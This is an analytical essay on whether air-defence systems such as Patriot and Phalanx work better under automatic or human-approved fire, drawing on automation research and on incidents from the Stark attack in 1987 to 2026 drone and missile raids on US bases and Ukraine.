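Experiments on levels of automation give some idea of what makes it harder to take back control. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people carry out a simulated control task that changed as they worked. They split the task into four jobs: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. They varied which jobs the person did and which the computer did, and made the automation fail several times.

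Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but people who had worked this way recovered less well when the computer failed. Letting the computer choose the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

Patriot does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the computer carries out the shot in both firing modes.

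In 2014 a German and American team pooled 18 experiments of this kind. For each one, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking. A score of +1 meant a result always rose with more automation, and −1 meant it always fell. Performance while the automation worked averaged +0.51. Performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand averaged −0.34, and awareness of the situation averaged −0.29. Workload averaged −0.24, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These scores measure how consistently a result rose or fell, not by how much.

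The harm was most likely when the automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. If the same is true in air defence, semi-automatic mode already carries this risk, because the computer ranks the targets and proposes the shot. Operators who approve each shot might then be less alert to the battle than the word "manual" suggests. But the pooled results come from complete breakdowns of the automation. A Patriot crew that switches modes keeps its tracks, labels and rankings, so it should lose less than the people in the experiments did.

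Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested air traffic controllers using an automated aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. When it was imperfect, their performance dropped significantly and they felt more confident about working without it. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do marginally more harm than one that raised false alarms.

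A crew that loses trust in the automation may also stay in manual mode too long. Trust recovers slowly after a failure, according to research that Hawley and colleagues cite. An operator who takes over because of a fault early in a raid could easily still be approving shots one by one when the main salvo arrives.

### The practice that automation takes away

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of how automation undermines the people meant to back it up. As Hawley and colleagues describe it, designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better, then leave a person to check that the machine is working properly. Judging that takes expertise, which people gain by doing the task that the machine now does.

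The first generation of supervisors may cope because they learned to do the work by hand, and their skills can hide the problem for years. Bainbridge asked where their successors would learn those skills. She also warned that an automatic controller can mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late for anyone to step in.

Her argument applies unevenly to Patriot. The first crews could draw on skills from the older Hawk system and from semi-automatic mode when defending against aircraft, but they had no such skills for ballistic missile defence, where they used automatic mode from the start.

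Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested imperfect decision aids in a simulated command task and, according to Hawley and colleagues, found that more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. A plausible reason is that people sensibly stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

Bainbridge's point can be used to argue for manual control or against it. Crews that seldom approve shots by hand will do it badly when they have to, so a commander who orders manual control at the start of a heavy raid is relying on a skill the unit may have lost. That seems to be a reason to use manual control all the time, but even practised operators may be too slow for a heavy raid. Suppose a rusty operator takes 20 seconds per decision and a practised one 15. Against 20 missiles in 60 seconds, the rusty operator stops three and the practised one four. Constant practice has stopped one extra missile,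 while 16 that the computer could have stopped, given enough interceptors, still get through. Practice would matter much more if many of the 20 tracks were friendly, because practised operators also catch more wrong labels.

Daily manual control also prepares operators poorly for a raid. On most days an operator handles one track at a time, with minutes to spare, so he does not learn to choose among a dozen. He also does not learn to supervise automatic fire, which he will need to do when a raid brings more targets than he can handle manually. Hawley and colleagues point out that a system with two modes requires training in both.

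The usual remedy is regular simulator practice, which lets crews work by hand without weakening a real city's defences. But instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about, and extreme situations, where a person's judgement matters most, are the hardest to reproduce. Hawley and colleagues also pass on the advice that crews should learn to do the job by hand before they use the automation, so that they have some basis for judging whether the computer is doing well.

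### What the Army found in its own crews

Patriot crews did not get this kind of preparation. According to Hawley, the Army reduced both its crews' experience level and their training after the 1991 Gulf War. Army investigators examining the 2003 shootings criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley also wrote in a 2007 review that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control shelters.

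Drills make routine actions fast and free the operator's attention for other things, but crews who are good at them may wrongly believe they are ready for combat. People under time pressure also tend to stick to one familiar way of working even when another would be better, and a crew that has practised only routines knows few alternatives.

In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare to test Post-Deployment Build 6, a major software update meant to fix many of the faults exposed in 2003. The unit completed its training events, but crews and individuals missed their performance goals. During the test, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still far too common. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the update required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

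It is hard to say how much of this was the crews' fault. Hawley warned that poorly prepared crews would undermine the test, because nobody could then tell whether the software or the preparation was at fault. The Army also tested a new battalion-level fire coordination centre, conceding that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. More people and a better air picture should reduce mistakes, but Hawley noted that the Army still had to show that the centre could reach decisions in time.

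Testers outside Hawley's group made the same complaint about a later version of the software. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*, a 2010 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training" and recommended better training. (MEADS was a more mobile system then in development.) The assessment gives this judgement in a single line without crew scores, so it is unclear how large the gap was or whether it was worse in one firing mode. The test also omitted a sustained operations phase, when the effects of long, dull shifts would have been most likely to appear.

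Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient, and that errors like those of 2003 still turned up in tests, particularly when events did not go as expected. But he credited the Army with teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its labels. The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed two years later seem to have absorbed that lesson. Most ranked uncritical acceptance of the computer's advice low among their worries because their training had stressed its dangers, though the more experienced specialists were more concerned. Soldiers also reported that they learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, often on deployment, and that real understanding took a good deal of training beyond certification.

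Much of this record comes from Hawley, who had been warning the Army about automation since 1992 and whose findings in effect supported his own warnings. Evidence from the board of inquiry, the evaluation centre and the Pentagon's testers makes it harder to attribute the conclusions to his views alone.

Poor training weakens a crew in both automatic and semi-automatic modes. Hawley argues that an automated system supervised by an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. Switching the same crew to semi-automatic mode may not make it a better check on the computer. An operator who does not understand the computer's labels well enough to question them will still approve most of its proposals, but with a delay. That delay puts people on the ground at greater risk and does little to protect aircrews.

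### From the laboratory to the battery

The experiments may not carry over to combat. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. They would rather build up knowledge from observation and draw design principles from it.

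Laboratory studies could overstate or understate how well crews recover when automation fails. Experimenters may make the automation fail several times in a session, so participants learn to expect it. A Patriot operator might see one dangerous mislabelling in a whole career, and would probably be less ready for it. On the other hand, a soldier with years at the console should recover better than someone who learned a task that week. Serving crews have less of that experience than their trainers, however. The 15 crew members in Drzymala and colleagues' main operator group averaged 2.9 years on Patriot, against 13 for the trainers. Laboratory participants also don't work under the fear that they could die if they are slow.

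Simulated control tasks, air traffic control and Patriot's own tests all suggest that people who rely on automation struggle when it fails, though the size of the effect is less certain. Unlike the experiments, the Patriot evidence does not compare the two modes under the same conditions, because no unit fights the same raid twice. A fairer comparison would put trained crews through identical simulated raids in both modes, with a few friendly aircraft hidden among the threats, and time every approval.

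Data on decision times would be useful on their own. If a decision takes 5 seconds rather than 15, a lone operator facing 20 missiles in 60 seconds lets half as many through.

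## When automatic defences were held back: 1987, 2003 and 2006

Nobody has published a comparison of that kind, so the evidence has to come from wars, where each raid happens only once. The three most directly relevant cases are the US frigate Stark in 1987, Patriot in Iraq in 2003, and the Israeli corvette Hanit in 2006. In each, people kept an automatic defence from firing on its own, at least partly to avoid hitting the wrong aircraft. This section starts with Patriot because its commanders tightened control in two steps and investigators wrote a good deal about what followed.

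### Patriot in 2003, from full trust to no permission

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The coalition had up to 40 American batteries in the region and 22 from four other countries.

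The crews had also learned not to question the system. Hawley's 2007 review describes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Army tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, the crews' training and procedures never reflected this.

In March 2003 Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The battery fired, and both airmen died. The rules allowed the shot because the system showed an attack on the battery itself. SpaceNews reported that a battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later. The Defense Science Board lists an incident, probably the same one, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site.

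After the Tornado shootdown, units began putting their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The following week, a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army's own history of the campaign described a "cluttered cyberspace", in which signals from too much equipment interfered with one another, as only a possible contributor.

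The tactical director, who was controlling the batteries from the battalion's shelter, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare them to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

A PAC-3 missile turns on its own seeker as it nears the target's predicted position, then destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead detected a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft, killing the pilot. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

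An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the director, who it believed had enough information to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. The board in effect expected the director to stop, within seconds, an engagement that the director had not meant to start.

A switch for each shot would quite possibly have saved the F/A-18, since readying the launchers would then have fired nothing and the false track might have vanished while the crew waited. But if the track had persisted, the operator would have seen a ballistic missile with a countdown running and little to mark it as false, so the protection would have come mostly from the delay. The Tornado crew's chances are harder to judge. The battery had under 10 seconds, and an operator who let the time run out would have saved the aircraft. If the threat had been a real anti-radiation missile, the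 same hesitation could have led to the loss of the battery's radar and perhaps some of its crew.

The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's permission to fire, which in Hawley's view took it out of the fight. The order ended the self-defence exception under which a battery had shot down the Tornado, and it also covered the ballistic missiles Patriot was there to stop.

The two restrictions would have had very different effects in a raid. The Army's history put the time available to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range missile that Iraq was using, at roughly 90 seconds. If a battalion with its launchers on standby needed 15 seconds to order them to ready, it would have 75 seconds left. A computer taking 2 seconds per track could handle 37 missiles in that time, more than a battery's original 32 interceptors could cover. The delay occurs only once per raid, so standby hardly reduces what the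 battery can do, provided someone gives the order promptly.

If a request to the Air Force takes two minutes to go up and come back, the battery cannot stop even one FROG-7, even with a better crew and no overload. The Air Force order moved the decision further from the battery. The Army drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same 90 seconds. Its history recommended considering more senior officers for command of the batteries, which would put experience where the decision had to be made.

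The order still had a plausible rationale. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,400 sorties a day and Patriot had just killed three airmen in two incidents, while Iraqi missiles were few. But the service that controlled permission to fire had many of its own people in the air, whereas a missile that got through would have mostly harmed soldiers on the ground and Kuwaitis. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order turned out well, but that outcome doesn't show whether it was a good decision.

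### How many missiles, and which ones Patriot let go

The published counts of Patriot's engagements in 2003 differ because they cover different things. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend, and found that batteries had engaged all nine. It was confident that eight engagements succeeded and thought the ninth probably had. In his 2007 review, Hawley counted 11 engagements by American units, with nine successful ones against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. In 2017 he wrote of 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which is imprecise because the software had classified one of those aircraft, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile.

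On Hawley's count, friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements. Of the 41,000 sorties the Board counted, Patriot hit about one in 20,500. Both figures describe the same two shots, the first relative to how often Patriot engaged a target and the second relative to how often pilots flew. The Board also pointed out that with some 60 batteries operating, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

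The Army's history gives a much larger number of Iraqi missiles, at least 23, because it includes cruise missiles and missiles that nobody fired at. The Arms Control Association broke the total down:

| What happened | Iraqi missiles |
|---|---|
| Patriot engaged them | 9 |
| Outside the range of every Patriot | 4 |
| Exploded shortly after launch | 1 |
| Not engaged, with no official reason | 9 |

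The last row matters most here because it would include any missile that got through because of manual control. The Army's history implied that crews may have left at least three of these nine alone because their paths looked harmless. Others were probably cruise missiles, since Patriot shot none of those down. Cruise missiles fly low, radars struggle to follow them, and crews can confuse them with aircraft. The batteries also had no general air defence role, so they may not have been looking hard for them.

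Both accounts can be true, including the Board's nine out of nine, if every missile in the last row was either a cruise missile or heading somewhere that Patriot was not defending. The Board added that the ballistic missiles caused no damage or loss of life to coalition forces. The Army dismissed several cruise missile attacks because they caused no casualties, but it also took them as a warning and conceded in its history that more of them might have forced a change of tactics.

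The public breakdown does not give dates for the nine unexplained missiles or the launchers' status when they flew. Some may have come while launchers were on standby or after the Air Force's order. No public account attributes a failure to intercept an Iraqi missile to either restriction, but that does not show that the restrictions did no harm. The people who wrote the accounts also had some interest in a clean record, and the Army colonel who reported the perfect score said it should silence the critics.

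### The Defense Science Board and the harder war to come

The Board compared nine engagements with 41,000 sorties and put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile, though the figures give a ratio nearer 4,600. It thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol was poorly suited to those conditions, so it called for more operator control.

Yet the Board also called that protocol "a design that would be needed for heavy missile attacks". A few paragraphs later it predicted that future conflicts would be more demanding than Iraq, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time, and again asked for more operator control. Hawley's 2007 review quotes a blunter passage in which the Board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and away from a fully automated one. Hawley later expected a saturation attack to overwhelm operators in that role.

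The obvious compromise between these positions, in which the computer fires at ballistic missiles on its own and people approve every shot at an aircraft, would not have saved either aircraft in 2003. The software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the missile that hit the F/A-18 had been fired at a supposed ballistic missile. The rule fails when the software mislabels a target, which is the error operators are supposed to catch.

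The Board's summary asks for a protocol that "allows" more oversight and control of major system actions, which need not mean manual control of every shot. A crew could let the computer fire during a dense volley and take closer control when one odd track appears on a quiet night. This is close to Hawley's own position, and he saw the Board's recommendations as reinforcing what his laboratory had told the Army a month earlier. The Board's full report is classified, so it is not publicly known whether it worked out how crews would change their level of control in a mixed raid.

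Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought operators could probably have more say without adding much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in Iraq, and he hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. Neither man gave timings, and no raid tested either claim. Coyle's claim is easy to believe for most of the war, because nine engagements in 30 days left operators with plenty of spare attention. It is much harder to believe when operators had under 10 seconds, as with the Tornado.

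Coyle also wanted commanders to tell batteries which aircraft were likely to fly overhead, and this may matter more than an extra switch. The Board found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were too poor for them to share and match their tracks. A battery's closest link was with its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. An operator in that position can delay a shot but has few facts to justify rejecting it, so more control without more information would mostly add delay. Delay is useful when attacks are infrequent, because a false track may disappear or an aircraft may turn away.

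Later attempts to use the 2003 figures to balance trust in automation against human control have to assume more incoming missiles than the defences faced in that war.

### USS Stark: a gun on standby

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Stark's Phalanx, a rapid-firing, radar-directed gun that can destroy incoming missiles without a person approving the shot, did not fire.

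Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the formal inquiry, found that Phalanx was still in standby when the missiles arrived (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted copy). The captain had given reporters a different account, saying that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to a 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article that draws on the Navy's inquiry and one by Congress, the gun was switched off until about a minute before the first hit, when the crew put it on standby.

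These accounts fit together if the captain was describing his usual policy and the others were describing that night. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* cites unnamed sources who said that Phalanx should have sounded an alarm in manual mode even though it would not have fired. On standby or switched off, it gave the crew less warning than the captain's cautious policy would have.

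The captain chose manual mode to avoid a false engagement, but nobody seems to have made a similar choice of standby. The ship was supposed to have her weapon stations manned, but the inquiry found that the technician who should have operated the gun and a fire-control radar had left on personal business, and that the weapons control officer's position was vacant when the aircraft began its attack.

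The Naval Institute's article gives the last minutes, with distances in nautical miles (1.85 km each):

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar picks up the Mirage 70 miles away |
| 21:02 | The Mirage's radar locks on to the ship for several seconds |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge says to wait |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship, 32.5 miles out |
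| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile from 22.5 miles |
| 21:08 | The crew challenges the pilot by radio, and he fires again. The crew puts Phalanx on standby |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The crew had only one aircraft to deal with, and an American radar plane had warned them of it an hour before, so they were not overloaded. The tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's combat centre, expected the Mirage to fly past. Sharp's inquiry found that the watch was preparing to collect data for the report it would have to write about the flight.

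The expectation was wrong but reasonable. Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American, and they passed over US warships every day. American commanders in the Gulf were more worried about mines and about the embarrassment of firing on a friendly power. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that, under the rules he had, the captain was right to keep Phalanx on what it called "remote-manual" and would have been derelict to leave it on automatic.

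That argument is fair about the policy, but manual control of a last-ditch gun has a built-in weakness. If Phalanx can hit a missile only within the last 2 km, an Exocet flying at about 300 m a second crosses that distance in under seven seconds. An operator already watching the screen with a finger on the switch might react in time, but anyone else would not. Keeping such a gun in manual therefore depends on switching it to automatic in time, which requires someone at the console who is watching for the moment to do so.

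At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards Stark. The Naval Institute's article argues that the tactical action officer should then have set Phalanx to automatic, locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft and turned the ship. Four minutes remained before the first hit, ample time to give those orders. The risk to friendly aircraft would also have been small, because the gun would have been on automatic for a few minutes with a single suspicious aircraft nearby, not for weeks with friendly aircraft passing every day.

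Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz. Her crew asked the pilot to identify himself, and while they waited they turned the ship to bring her weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, a radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles. The Mirage never turned towards them, and they did not fire. These preparations left Coontz far better placed than Stark to survive an attack, and she was no more likely to shoot a friendly pilot by mistake.

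The operator of a system on the Stark that detects hostile radar signals had also turned off its audible missile alarm because, he said later, it sounded too easily and distracted him from other work. Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse brought on by false alarms. Turning it off may not have mattered, because neither of the system's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The system may have lacked up-to-date data on the Exocet or failed to identify it.

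Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in near the edge of Phalanx's arc of coverage, and the crew had let a routine calibration of the gun lapse. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reported that the captain blamed the equipment, saying the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Sharp rejected this and found that the ship's combat system could have defended her if used properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Sharp had the better evidence about the crew, though nobody can prove what the gun would have hit. An earlier warning to the pilot might have prevented the attack without the ship firing a shot.

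### INS Hanit: the same worry, a thinner record

The Israeli case looks similar, but the evidence for it is much weaker. On 14 July 2006, during the war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile struck the corvette Hanit off Beirut and killed four of her crew. A second missile hit a merchant ship. Hanit carried a Phalanx gun and interceptor missiles, but neither stopped the attack.

According to press accounts of the Israeli navy's inquiry, the crew had not set these defences to fire automatically because naval intelligence did not expect Hezbollah to have such a missile and Israeli aircraft were flying close to the ship. Some accounts add that the captain did not know that part of the defence was off. Israel has made far less of its inquiry public than the United States has of its inquiry into the attack on Stark, so the exact mode of Hanit's gun, and who chose it, are known only from press reports.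 If the accounts are right, the worry about friendly aircraft mattered only because nobody expected a missile. A crew that expected one would presumably have weighed the risk to the aircraft differently or asked them to keep clear.

Each ship faced only one or two missiles, so the crew had no queue of targets. A faster operator would not have helped, because the operator did not know there was anything to decide. The two cases are good evidence that a defence held back to avoid friendly fire can be useless against a surprise attack if nobody is ready to switch it on. They are not evidence about Hawley's saturation attack, in which the crew knows missiles are coming but cannot keep up.

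### Tower 22: an unknown object on the screen

On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. At first this looked like a clear case of a crew holding fire. The drone arrived as an American one was returning, and officials said the crew had mistaken it for that one and had not immediately engaged the air defences, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. If so, the three soldiers died because of the fear of hitting a friendly aircraft.

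Eight days later The Intercept (2024) reported a preliminary military finding that nobody had detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for the base's radar. An airman said the radar had been broken for 80% of his time at the base.

The full investigation supported neither version completely. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report of more than 4,500 pages, though the Army withheld over half of it. At about 5:31 a.m. the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew were following the American drone as it came in to land, with a powerful camera trained on it. Nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat, and four minutes later it hit the sleeping quarters. Crew members told investigators they had seen two objects on their screens and judged them to be birds or too far away to matter.

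The investigators blamed the crew for failing to "interrogate or assess" the object. This was a more basic failure than mistaking an enemy for a friend, because the crew made no real attempt to identify it. The friendly drone distracted them, and the attackers may have timed their drone to arrive with it. The investigators also blamed inadequate drills, exhaustion after long night shifts and a watch leader who did not feel empowered to make important decisions. The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight.

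At the 2.9 km a minute used earlier for a Shahed-129, a drone covers only about 12 km in four minutes, well short of the 54 km horizon that gave a crew a quarter of an hour. Four minutes was still long enough for one person to make several decisions and for the base to be told to take cover. The father of one of the dead soldiers made the same point.

Tower 22 also had little to fire, since its only defences against drones were electronic systems meant to disable them or push them off course. Four months before the attack, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. It had also refused a better radar. An automatic gun would have had the unknown object in range, but an American drone was landing nearby. Permission to fire at unknown tracks might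 have saved the soldiers, but it might also have brought down the American drone if that drone was mislabelled. That would have been a much less serious mistake, since no one was aboard.

### Kuwait, March 2026: nothing on the screen

The strike on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait killed six American soldiers on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. As with Tower 22, the first official account did not rule out a failed interception. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described a projectile that had got past the air defences.

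The Army's investigation placed the failure earlier, finding that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before it hit, according to the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had been in bunkers since about 7 that morning. After the all-clear at about 9:38, they took off their protective gear, and the drone came through the roof some 20 minutes later.

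*Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (News, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the findings told The Washington Post "None of the sensors picked it up" and described a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically on to the headquarters. Briefers told the families that the drone used new technology that nobody could have detected at the time. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and an army has a motive to make such a claim when explaining its own losses.

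Survivors dispute much of the Army's account, but their complaint is about missing equipment. Several soldiers swore they had tried to get a dedicated counter-drone system before the attack, and one was told it was "not a priority" for the site. The only American air defence support was a Patriot more than 10 miles away, ill-equipped to shoot down drones, according to the Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. The Army maintained that all its bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. Neither side alleges that an operator saw the drone on a screen and waited too long, or that a commander had switched off automatic fire.

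Automatic fire needs a track, so it could not have helped against a drone that no sensor had found. Attributing the six deaths to distrust of automation would require evidence that a track existed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that one did, though such evidence could be hidden in the nearly 400-page report, large parts of which are redacted, including more than 50 pages that are fully blanked out.

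Overload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that investigators described the opening hours as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, and found that the defenders had intercepted most of what Iran launched. In such a raid, sensors and crews could miss a detectable drone because they were busy elsewhere. The public findings do not show whether this happened or whether no radar could have seen the drone. The remedy depends on which it was, since an overloaded sensor network may need more automation to sort its tracks, while one that could not detect the drone needs different sensors.

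## Mass raids since 2022: automatic fire and the supply of interceptors

Ukraine has the fullest public record of raids big enough to overload a defence, because its Air Force regularly publishes how many drones and missiles Russia launched and how many the defenders stopped. In the 2026 figures, the largest raids do not have the highest share of weapons getting through. This suggests that slow human approval is not the main reason weapons get through, since its effect should be greatest in the largest raids. The share depends far more on the type of weapon and, for ballistic missiles, probably on how many interceptors the defenders had left.

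### What got through

Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles on 13 and 14 May 2026, its largest drone attack so far, and killed 24 people in Kyiv, according to Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*. On the morning of the 14th, the Air Force counted 1,428 drones, of which the defenders had shot down or jammed 1,362, or 95% (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russians launch record 1,428 drones against Ukraine in one day*). The totals probably differ because more drones arrived after the morning count.

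The Air Force also breaks its counts down by weapon. The table compares two very large raids, one on the night of 14 May (*Russia launched 56 missiles and 675 UAVs over Ukraine at night*) and one on 20 November (Interfax-Ukraine, *Air defense forces shoot down 82 out of 84 Russian cruise*).

| Threat | Stopped on 14 May | Stopped on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 12 of 18 | 3 of about 27 |
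| Kinzhal (air-launched ballistic missile) | 0 of 3 | none listed |
| Cruise missiles | 29 of 35 | 79 of 84 |
| Drones, including decoys | 652 of 675 | 380 of 404 |

On one night in May, ballistic and Kinzhal missiles made up 3% of the objects Russia launched but about a quarter of those that hit something. These missiles also carry much larger warheads than a Shahed drone.

The November headline is misleading because its count of 82 missiles stopped includes the three ballistic missiles that the defenders intercepted, while its total of 84 covers only cruise missiles. President Volodymyr Zelensky counted 110 missiles that night, 27 of them ballistic (Журавльов, 2026, *Росія атакувала Україну 110 ракетами, 27 з яких*). On his total, the defenders stopped 75% of the missiles, not the 98% that the headline implies.

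The defenders did worse against smaller raids in the following weeks. On 1 December they stopped 23 of 36 cruise missiles, according to NV's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026). On 2 December they stopped 57 of 77 drones, though up to ten were still in the air when the Air Force published its count, according to UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 77 drones, most of them jet-powered* (2026). On the night of 3 December they stopped 44 of 71 drones, according to Укрінформ's *ППО знешкодила 44 із 71 безпілотника, якими росіяни з вечора атакували Україну* (2026).

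The defenders stopped 95% of drones in a record raid but 62% in a small one, so raid size alone cannot explain the difference. By the time of the small raid, Russia was using more jet-powered drones, and Kyiv also blamed new speed limits on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite internet service, for weakening its defences, according to AP's *Russia says its air defenses intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026).

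National totals can hide an overloaded battery, however, because a raid that leaves most of the hundreds of crews idle may overwhelm the few in its path. Saturation can also build up over days. During the May attacks, Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that the pauses were too short for people to rest, and that the pace was tiring crews, overloading equipment and using up more ammunition.

The figures for other countries are harder to compare. Russia's Defence Ministry said it intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night of 16 November 2026, but Kyiv does not normally disclose how many it launches, so outsiders cannot work out what share got through. Iran's first direct attack on Israel, in April 2024, involved about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. The Israeli military said that it and its allies stopped 99% of them. For the 12-day war of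 June 2025, in which Iran fired some 550 ballistic missiles, the Israeli military reported a success rate of about 86%. Israel generally lets missiles heading for open ground fall, whereas Ukraine counts everything Russia launches, so the two countries' percentages are not equivalent.

In the 2026 war, Iran fired at bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites a senior US official who said that a ballistic missile got through in Jordan in July, during a combined barrage of missiles and drones, and killed American soldiers. These accounts do not give the totals needed to calculate a leak rate for the Gulf states.

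On 9 September Iran fired 20 missiles at an air base in Jordan that American forces use. Jordan said that defences intercepted 18 and that the other two fell in uninhabited areas, but the attack damaged nine US aircraft, according to Militarnyi's *USA Used More Than 60 Patriot Missiles to Repel Iranian Attack* (2026). Falling debris could have caused the damage. If it didn't, at least one missile that Jordan reported as intercepted or as falling in an uninhabited area hit the base.

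All of these counts record the threats that defenders missed but leave out the friendly aircraft they hit, such as the US F-15Es that Kuwaiti forces shot down in the same war.

### Which modes the crews used

Whether Ukrainian Patriot crews used automatic mode against Kinzhals does not appear to be public. Ukraine said that a Patriot shot one down over Kyiv on 4 May 2023, and that its defences stopped six more on the night of 16 May. Footage of the second attack appeared to show about 30 interceptors launching within a couple of minutes, or about one every four seconds. An operator who took 15 seconds over each approval could not have kept up, even by firing in pairs. But a crew expecting the missiles might have approved launches much faster, so the footage makes automatic mode likely but does not prove it.

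In July 2026 Ivan Stupak, a military commentator and former officer of Ukraine's security service, said that a missile shortage had forced Patriot crews out of automatic mode, in which the system detected a target and fired two missiles at it. He said crews now fired one missile at a time by hand, and the operator chose which targets to engage and in what order, according to РБК-Україна's *Брак ракет до Patriot змусив українську ППО перейти на ручний режим* (2026). Stupak does not speak for the Air Force. The New York Times also reported in July that the shortage had radically changed Ukraine's Patriot tactics, according to the summary in *Україна кардинально змінила тактику застосування Patriot через дефіцит ракет*.

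Ihnat later confirmed part of this, saying that Ukrainian crews had learned to fire a single missile at a single target, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have changed their tactics for using the Patriot*. He did not say which mode they used.

If Stupak is right, the crews had an unusual reason for switching to manual control. They distrusted how the computer used missiles and were not worried about hitting a friendly aircraft. Approving each shot also has little downside when the launchers are nearly empty.

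### Two missiles at once, or one and then another

The main benefit that supporters of manual control can claim in a raid is that it rations interceptors. A person can refuse to spend a $4 million interceptor on a cheap drone, and can fire one missile where the computer would fire two. How much this saves depends on the firing doctrine, which is the rule for how many interceptors to fire at each target and when.

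If each interceptor hits 70% of the time, rather than the 80% in the earlier example, firing two at once stops the target 91% of the time. Firing the second only after a miss, which soldiers call "shoot-look-shoot", has the same success rate but uses an average of 1.3 missiles per target instead of two, so 16 interceptors cover about 12 targets instead of 8.

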